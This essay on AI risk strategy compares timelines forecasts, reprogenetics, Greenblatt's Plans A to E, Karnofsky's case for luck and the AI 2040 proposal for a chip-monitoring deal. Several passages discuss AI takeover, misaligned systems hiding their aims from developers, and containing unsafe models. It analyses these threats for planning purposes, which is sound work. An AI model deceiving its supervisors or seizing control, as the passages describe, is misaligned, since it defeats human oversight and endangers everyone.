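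Forecasters have changed their estimates too. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, by some point in 2027 an AI company would rather keep its automated researchers than the best human team in the world. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years. His co-founder Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" a better than even chance of arriving before 2028. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found that company leaders were the only group that had mostly been too optimistic, and they were only slightly so.

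Legg's "Minimal AGI" may be much easier to reach than a system that can take over the world. But suppose there is an even chance that AGI in Benson-Tilsen's sense arrives before 2028. The earlier rescue would still gain 2.7 points if the hazard rate were 5% in every later year, but only about 0.007 points if it were 20%. So the value of reprogenetics depends less on how likely AGI is next year than on how long AGI would take if the current methods fell short. The METR trend and Legg's estimate provide little evidence about that.

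### Planning for short timelines or long ones

Anyone who works on AI risk has a milder version of this problem. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues in *Broad Timelines* that experts disagree too much for anyone to plan around a single date. His own median for transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over if it were misaligned and is doubling the pace of technological progress, is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. A book, for example, takes about five years to have much effect. He sees a 1 in 5 chance that AI transforms the world first, so the book keeps 80% of its value. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to have much effect, he guesses that it will remain the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that AI transforms the world first.

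Reprogenetics loses much more. Ord puts half his probability on transformative AI arriving before 2038 and a tenth on it arriving more than a century from now. Spreading the remaining 40% evenly on a logarithmic scale gives about a 27% chance that it hasn't arrived by year 40. It also gives about a 4% chance that it arrives between years 40 and 50, which is close to what Benson-Tilsen gets from a 5% hazard rate.

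Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of Ord's post but thought most people should focus on short timelines. He put a 25% chance on full automation of AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. He thinks people have more leverage in short-timeline worlds because fewer others are working on them, the risk is higher, and it is easier to plan for a world that still looks like today's. He also expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AGI takes longer, more so than work aimed at long timelines would if AGI came sooner.

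Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill take a position in between in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They compare worlds where AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 and 2045. People who already know the field and can start at once probably have the most leverage over AI takeover if timelines are short. Funders may do more in the 2035 world, because it takes time to train researchers and build organisations that can use large sums. Efforts to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing a small group from seizing power, probably matter most if timelines are long. Taylor and MacAskill also estimate that a future without AI takeover would be worth 30 to 50% more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 one, so a project for 2027 has to reduce the risk by that much more to be as valuable. They admit they could easily have reached a different ranking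 on another day.

Even their longest timeline is too short for reprogenetics, since a child born in 2027 would be 18 in 2045. Benson-Tilsen also reverses Greenblatt's argument about leverage. He thinks that if AGI is five years away and alignment isn't easy, there are few outs, so those worlds deserve less weight. The two disagree partly about dates and partly about which worlds are winnable. If present researchers can solve alignment, their work matters most when timelines are short. Otherwise, worlds with short timelines are mostly lost unless governments stop AI development, and more of the remaining chance of avoiding catastrophe is in worlds where AGI arrives later.

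Some slow research can be useful even on short timelines. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people can leave an unfinished research agenda for AI systems to take up later. This might help with the stem-cell biology that reprogenetics needs, but AI could not shorten the time the resulting children would take to grow up.

### Adults, children and the law

Because of that delay, many people ask why Benson-Tilsen doesn't try to make adults smarter instead. He agrees that would be better if it worked soon, and says he would probably join a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without one, he expects adult methods to take decades too. Adult brains are less flexible, and drugs, cells and electrodes are hard to deliver through the skull and the blood–brain barrier. Nobody knows which intervention would work, so researchers would have to run many experiments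 in sequence, each taking months or years. Reprogenetics, by contrast, can use data from people who are already alive. In a discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he acknowledged that brain implants or signalling molecules could in theory be much faster.

One commenter objected that, unlike adults, children who don't exist yet can't consent. Benson-Tilsen answered that parents already make many choices for future children, and that clinics should collect the children's later views and show them to new parents. This feedback would help later generations more than the first.

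Other critics thought the plan was politically hopeless, because many countries restrict genetic modification of embryos and much of the public opposes it. One of them added that this means AI timelines don't affect whether anyone does the research. Benson-Tilsen said dozens of people had given short timelines as a main reason for doubting the research would help. He also disputed some of the evidence on public opinion, since one survey a critic cited covered only Australians and didn't ask about intelligence. But he acknowledged that in a 2020 Pew survey of several countries, people generally saw changing a baby's genes for intelligence as a misuse of technology, although many supported changing them to prevent serious disease. He hopes families who want healthier children will pay for most of the technology, because the same methods work for both health and intelligence.

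### The history of eugenics

In the early 20th century, governments in several democracies forcibly sterilised people they considered unfit. A commenter argued that the eugenicists of that period also meant well, and that reprogenetics repeats their pattern of overpromising, getting the details wrong and appealing to prejudice. The commenter wanted a detailed argument for why it would go better this time.

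Benson-Tilsen replied that eugenics lets the state or an elite decide which traits are good, while he wants parents to decide for their own children. He proposes legal protection for that choice, independent checks on companies' claims, and research to make the scores work equally well for people of every ancestry. He accepts that social pressure could narrow parents' choices and that an authoritarian government might breed for obedience, but he thinks these dangers are too small or too unlikely to outweigh the benefits. He didn't give the commenter the argument they asked for, because he is less interested in proving that things will go well than in finding ways to improve the outcome.

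The AI argument for reprogenetics is also in tension with his own definition of eugenics. He defines it as putting the good of society above the good of the child, yet in his essay he wants a generation of children partly so that they can save everyone else. He acknowledges in the comments that this reasoning somewhat treats children as instruments, and says that society should mostly leave AI out of it and judge reprogenetics by whether it is good for the children. If society takes that advice, advocates will have to win support for the technology without the argument that makes it an out.

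## Greenblatt's plans for different levels of political will

Reprogenetics needs decades, and many people who work on AI risk expect to have only a few years. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, considers what they should do with that time. His answer depends on political will, meaning how much delay and cost governments and AI companies will accept to reduce the risk. He describes five situations and a plan for each:

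| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time gained for safety work | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, including the major powers | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety and let AI capabilities rise slowly |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Secure a lead over rivals and spend it on safety |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Spend its lead on safety, then quickly hand the work over to AI systems |
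| D | A small team inside a company | Very little | Use a limited share of computing power to get safety research done and prepare for a handover |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Try to raise political will |

Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The plans describe circumstances as much as choices. A safety researcher at an AI company can choose whether to prepare for having ten years or three months, but doesn't control how much time there will be.

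Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly work on Plans C and D, even though humanity is much more likely to survive under Plan A.

### Research or political will

People can lower the overall risk by making takeover less likely in a given situation or by moving the world into a better situation. The table below compares the five plans. The 7% and 75% figures are Greenblatt's, and all the others are illustrative.

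| Plan | Probability of this situation | Takeover risk | Contribution to total risk | Gain from cutting the risk by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 7% | 0.35 points | 0.04 points |
| B | 10% | 15% | 1.5 points | 0.15 points |
| C | 25% | 25% | 6.3 points | 0.6 points |
| D | 40% | 50% | 20 points | 2.0 points |
| E | 20% | 75% | 15 points | 1.5 points |

The total risk is about 43%. Research that helps only under Plan A would barely reduce it, because that situation is unlikely and has little risk left to remove. Plan E contributes a lot of risk, but hardly anyone in that situation would use the research. If the research cut Plan E's risk by a fiftieth instead of a tenth, the total would fall by only 0.3 percentage points. Research would therefore reduce the total most under Plan D, followed by Plan C.

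Moving the world to a better situation lowers the risk by the difference between the two situations' risks. If campaigners shift one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan C, the total risk falls by 0.25 points. A one-point shift from D to A lowers it by 0.43 points. To match the 2 points that research gains under Plan D, campaigners would have to shift 8 percentage points from D to C, or about 4.7 from D to A. Shifting 4.7 points to Plan A would nearly double its chance.

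The arithmetic can't show whether it is easier to make Plan D less dangerous or to turn it into Plan C. But it explains why Greenblatt stresses company staff and leaders, who can do both. A researcher inside a company can reduce the danger under Plan D and can also persuade the leadership to use its lead to work on safety, which turns Plan D into Plan C.

Research for the worse situations may also be useful in the better ones, since someone with ten years can still use a method that takes three months. *AI 2040*, the best-known version of Plan A, seems to partly reflect this view. In a discussion of it, one of its writers said that the section of their alignment roadmap on handing over to AI systems assumes Plan C, which allows much less time.

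Plan C depends on a company having a lead. By 2026 many people considered Anthropic level with OpenAI. If two companies are level, neither can stop for six months without falling behind. They would have to slow down together, which takes more political will than Plan C assumes. So the figures for Plan C should depend on both how close the race is and how much the leading company cares about safety.

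### Why a pessimist would do the sums differently

A pessimist can accept Greenblatt's five situations and reject his conclusion. Suppose a pessimist puts the risk of takeover at 60% under Plan A and 99% under Plan D, and gives the situations the same probabilities as before. Now suppose a piece of research would double the odds of avoiding takeover under Plan D:

| | With the earlier figures | With the pessimist's figures |
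|---|---|---|
| Research that doubles the odds under Plan D | 6.7 points | 0.4 points |
| Shifting one percentage point from Plan D to Plan A | 0.43 points | 0.39 points |

The two planners nearly agree on the value of political will, but their estimates of the value of the research differ by a factor of 17. For the pessimist, doubling the odds of success under Plan D is worth no more than shifting one percentage point of probability to Plan A, so a campaign for an international agreement could easily be the better choice.

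In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says he thinks alignment will take more than three months and probably more than a year. With only human researchers, he thinks even a decade probably wouldn't be enough. One reason he expects it to take this long is that a misaligned AI which understands its situation might hide its aims until it no longer needs to, so developers can't rely on seeing failures and fixing them. He also expects methods to change several times between today's systems and superintelligence. Developers may have to stop and redo a training run more than once, which would add further delay.

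This is a strong argument against expecting Plan C to work as intended, but a rushed handover could still succeed if alignment turns out to be easier than Kokotajlo expects. Greenblatt gives humanity a 25% chance of avoiding takeover under Plan E, where almost nobody makes an effort, so most of that chance must come from similar luck.

### Karnofsky's case for luck

In *Success without dignity* (2023), a reply to Yudkowsky's "dignity" post, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argues that humanity could get lucky. He gives it more than a 10% chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the groups working on AI risk grow no larger or more influential and have no surprising insights.

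Karnofsky's story has two stages. In the first, companies build AI systems of roughly human ability, and the systems turn out to be safe. They have learned human concepts from huge amounts of text, so fairly little further training may be enough to make them do what their supervisors want. Companies also check them for bad behaviour for commercial reasons, such as fear of lawsuits. Karnofsky thinks alignment at this level could be easy, but that it could also be extremely hard.

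In the second stage, someone could still build a more dangerous system, but safe AI systems now greatly outnumber unsafe ones and can do a lot of work. They might find a cheap method of alignment that also works for much more capable systems. They might produce a convincing demonstration of danger and help persuade governments to monitor AI development strictly. Or they might get so good at fixing security flaws that people could contain even very capable systems. Karnofsky thinks any of these might be enough, and that the safe systems could then use their numbers to keep the unsafe ones rare.

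Karnofsky considers three objections:

- AI systems might become far more capable than their supervisors before anyone has safe systems of human ability to help.
- Even human-level ability might be very hard to get without ambitious, misaligned aims, as Soares argued in a long discussion with him.
- A few unsafe systems might be able to cause a catastrophe even if safe ones greatly outnumber them, because attack is easier than defence.

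He finds all three objections plausible but thinks each is less than 50% likely to be right. Together, they could still make the story unlikely to hold. If any one of them would be fatal and each independently has a 45% chance of being right, the story holds only 0.55³, or about 17%, of the time. At 50% each, it holds 12.5% of the time. Both figures fit his estimate of more than 10%.

One of his favourable signs has also weakened. In 2023 the most capable models were trained mostly by predicting text and very little by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Karnofsky thought this was good for safety because systems had few chances to gain from deceiving their supervisors, but he guessed that the situation would get worse. By 2026, a commenter on *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* described reinforcement learning as an increasingly large share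 of training.

Karnofsky is also hopeful because, he says, successful human efforts usually look like "dumpster fires" from close up. He mentions the eradication of smallpox and the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945. A mosquito net full of holes may still prevent malaria. A commenter on *Success without dignity* drew the opposite lesson from social media and the food industry, which changed society for the worse in some ways while companies did little to prevent it. Both lists are selective, and neither includes a problem where the first serious failure might leave no chance to recover.

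His story has consequences for people choosing what to work on. Karnofsky thinks many ordinary things help, including good relations with regulators, clear public communication and better security. He says pessimists commonly think that only a miracle can save humanity, so almost nothing matters except buying time and supporting unusually brilliant people. He suspects this view appeals to people who would rather do deep intellectual work than deal with public relations.

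That suspicion is fair, but pessimists could say something similar about him, since "every little bit helps" is a comfortable belief for anyone who likes the job they already have. Whether it is true depends on how many of the worlds with low political will are winnable, not on either side's motives.

### Whether safety staff should leave AI companies

The dispute over these worlds matters in practice because Plans C and D need people inside the companies who care about safety. In *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, Karnofsky recommends alignment research, standards and monitoring, information security, and AI projects that are successful and careful. He admits that the last is highly controversial, and that many of his readers assume such projects do more harm than good.

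Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published the essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* in October 2026. If safety-minded staff take his advice, the companies may lose the people Greenblatt's plans depend on.

Under the first set of illustrative figures, if every safety-minded employee left and every Plan D situation became a Plan E situation, the risk in those situations would rise from 50% to 75%, adding 10 percentage points to the total risk. To offset this, the departures would have to alarm the public enough to shift almost 15 percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A.

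With the pessimist's figures and a 99.9% risk under Plan E, the same departures would add less than 0.4 percentage points. Shifting 0.9 percentage points to Plan A would offset that. So someone who thinks Plan D is nearly hopeless should find Bengio's advice much more attractive than Greenblatt would, even if they agree about how the public would react.

In practice, people leave one at a time. A single departure might slightly weaken a safety team, or the company might replace the person with someone less cautious. But a person who stays may also help the company build more capable systems or make it look more responsible than it is. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project doubts that good intentions inside companies have much effect, arguing that under present conditions companies will follow market incentives instead of taking the safer path.

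Some people also have more influence after they leave. Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and then led the work on *AI 2027*, a scenario that ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people read it, including US Vice President Vance. But most employees who resign will not find an audience like that.

A safety researcher could reasonably do different things at different companies. Under Plan D, they are most valuable where they control some computing power or can delay a release. A researcher who can do neither, and whose leaders ignore their warnings, is already in something close to Plan E. Greenblatt's advice for Plan E is to work on political will, which may be easier from outside the company.

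### The AI 2040 version of Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out a detailed version of Plan A. It proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. Without the delay, the group expects it around 2030. *AI 2040* also uses letters for the alternatives, but these don't quite match Greenblatt's. According to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Plan B in *AI 2040* is to sabotage other countries' projects to gain time, Plan D is a race to superintelligence, and an extra Plan S would shut AI development down completely.

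Kokotajlo gave Rodriguez and Cox four principles for the deal. Governments should buy time by preventing an explosion in AI capabilities. Companies should publish how they train their models and what they learn. Many companies and countries should have access to powerful AI, so that nobody gets a monopoly. The deal should also be reversible. If it collapsed, governments would destroy the data centres built since it began, because otherwise the race would restart with far more computing power than before.

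The two governments would control the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones and put them in data centres that both sides could inspect, so neither would have to trust the other. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. It also reports a calculation that a country which hid the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them.

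AI would continue to advance until the mid-2030s, when development would pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts. People would keep these systems in secure data centres and use them to work on alignment. If alignment were still unsolved by 2040, the pause could continue.

The authors don't recommend a much longer delay from the start, because they expect the deal to weaken with time. Alexander points out that the Iran nuclear agreement barely lasted two years. Hidden projects would keep progressing, and better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous systems on modest hardware.

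The authors think there is a 5 to 20% chance that this plan or something like it happens, and Kokotajlo thinks it would still have about a 15% risk of total catastrophe. Those figures imply a 4 to 17% chance that humanity follows such a plan and survives. Kokotajlo compares the plan to "playing Russian roulette with everyone", but considers every alternative worse.

Some pessimists doubt that even Plan A would work. Soares expects people who work on alignment with the help of AI systems to settle on wrong answers. But he told Mowshowitz's readers that he could imagine humanity surviving through a different out, if the attempt produced evidence that persuaded world leaders to shut down AI development.

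### The complaint that it is a wish-list

Alexander, who did some of the writing for Plan A, calls it "a wish list." It assumes that the American government would make only good choices, while other countries would behave as they realistically might, including by trying to take advantage of America.

Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, called much of the plan "very unrealistic and deeply naive" about politics. He saw little reason to think China would agree, and compared the plan's disputed assumptions, built on one another, to a highly leveraged bet. He would rather societies muddled through by trial and error. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the plan seems to assume political leaders will share the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028. The commenter thought a government that took superintelligence that seriously would probably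 take over the AI companies, a possibility the scenario leaves out.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* agrees that events will never follow the plan exactly. It compares the plan to those for the Normandy landings, which quickly diverged from reality but were needed to coordinate the invasion. It also argues that a ten-year delay leaves far more room for trial and error than a race does.

The Normandy comparison is a good answer to people who complain about the details, but a weaker answer to Krier's doubts about China, because the Allied governments had already agreed to invade. The estimate of 5 to 20% answers those doubts better. Plan A assumes that America acts wisely and works out what should follow, without predicting that it will. Readers can dispute the estimate, but it keeps Plan A from being the kind of comfortable improbability Yudkowsky criticised.

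Alexander thinks a plan that probably won't happen can still be useful in two ways. People can compare other proposals with it and ask whether those would lead anywhere better. And if a crisis suddenly makes leaders willing to act, they are likely to pick up whatever plausible plan is available. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, at first thought Plan A required too many unlikely things to go right. According to Mowshowitz, he then decided that this reflected how hard the problem is, and that Plan A was the best plan so far.

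But supporters can still make a mistake when they say that every alternative is worse, because the 15% risk under Plan A assumes that the two governments have already agreed. People can only push for that agreement, so the relevant comparison is between the value of pushing for it and the value of other work. With the first set of illustrative figures, a campaign that raised the chance of Plan A from 5% to 6%, and lowered the chance of Plan D by the same amount, would lower the total risk by 0.43 percentage points.

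The plan could also do harm if superintelligence isn't coming soon, because governments would have slowed a useful technology and gained new powers over computing for no good reason. Krier fears they would use those powers for repression. The authors reply that the US government can already seize control of companies or block their models, and that publishing research would let the public see what officials see. Mowshowitz, who supports serious work on such plans, accepts that carrying this one out would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050.

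Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, is unsure which of these worlds he lives in. He suggests that both sides agree on warning signs in advance, such as unemployment above 25% or an exceptionally severe pandemic, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them appear. This would avoid most of the harm in worlds where AI stays manageable. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone could get people to keep such an agreement, since they have already kept going after several developments they once treated as red lines. The signs might also come too late if superintelligence arrives before mass unemployment.

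Greenblatt thinks Plan A is unlikely but worth pushing for, partly because a weaker version would still help. Checking on data centres and publishing research would achieve a lot even if governments did little else. In the discussion *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one of the authors similarly argued that even a loose agreement would be a significant improvement. If they are right, Plan A could help without every part succeeding, so multiplying the chances of all its parts would make it look worse than it is.

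### Plans with several ways to succeed

The safety plans of AI companies may be more fragile. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* examines the one Google published in April 2025, which the essay's author considered the best from any leading company. The author finds eight conditions that must all hold:

1. AI capabilities improve at a fairly predictable pace, without large jumps.
2. After a dangerous ability appears, there is enough time to work out how to handle it.
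3. Google or somebody else can tell what level of ability is dangerous.
4. Tests reveal dangerous abilities when models have them.
5. The AI systems that help with alignment research are aligned themselves, or people can easily spot that they aren't, or people can supervise them well enough that it doesn't matter.
6. Google spends enough of its computing power on alignment research instead of something more profitable.
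7. An AI system capable enough to solve alignment isn't itself a threat to humanity's survival.
8. A system short of superintelligence can solve alignment.

If each condition has a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, there is only a 43% chance that all eight hold. The sixth depends on political will inside the company. It might hold under Plan C, but under Plan D a small team has to work with whatever computing power it gets.

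The list may make Google's position look worse than it is. The plan can fail without causing a catastrophe, because Google could notice a problem and change course, or a government could step in. The essay was mostly written in 2025, and its author isn't sure how much companies' plans have changed since then.

The fifth condition is less demanding than the others because it can hold in three ways. If each way has an independent 50% chance, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one holds. Google also has a second line of defence, limiting the harm a misaligned model can do. The essay's author wants much more of this, with plans in which one action works if condition A is true, another if A is false but B is true, and so on.

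Suppose three independent routes each have a 30% chance of preventing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But routes that look separate often depend on the same thing. Suppose all three work only if the company's leaders take safety seriously, which has a 50% chance, and each then has a 60% chance of working. Each route still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 47%, and adding more routes of the same kind cannot raise it above 50%.

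Extra routes also take money and attention. If a team could give one route a 40% chance of success by concentrating on it, but three routes only 15% each, the chance that at least one of the three succeeds would be 39%, slightly lower than for the single route. A commenter on the essay therefore favoured measures that need few resources and don't get in each other's way, such as publishing stories about AI systems that behave well, in the hope that future models learn from them.

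According to the essay, MIRI's comparison of four possible futures implies that an international halt, with the ability to shut AI projects down, depends on the fewest conditions and could succeed in several ways. But a footnote rightly adds that the number of conditions matters less than the chance that they all hold, and one of the conditions for MIRI's halt is an agreement between rival governments.

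The essay recommends that companies publish what they would do if a step in their main plan failed, and that governments require them to plan for different speeds of AI progress. Greenblatt's scheme already does something similar for political will by giving people something to do whether governments cooperate, only one company acts, or almost nobody does. It helps less if alignment is too hard to solve in a few months, because that would make both Plans C and D fail.
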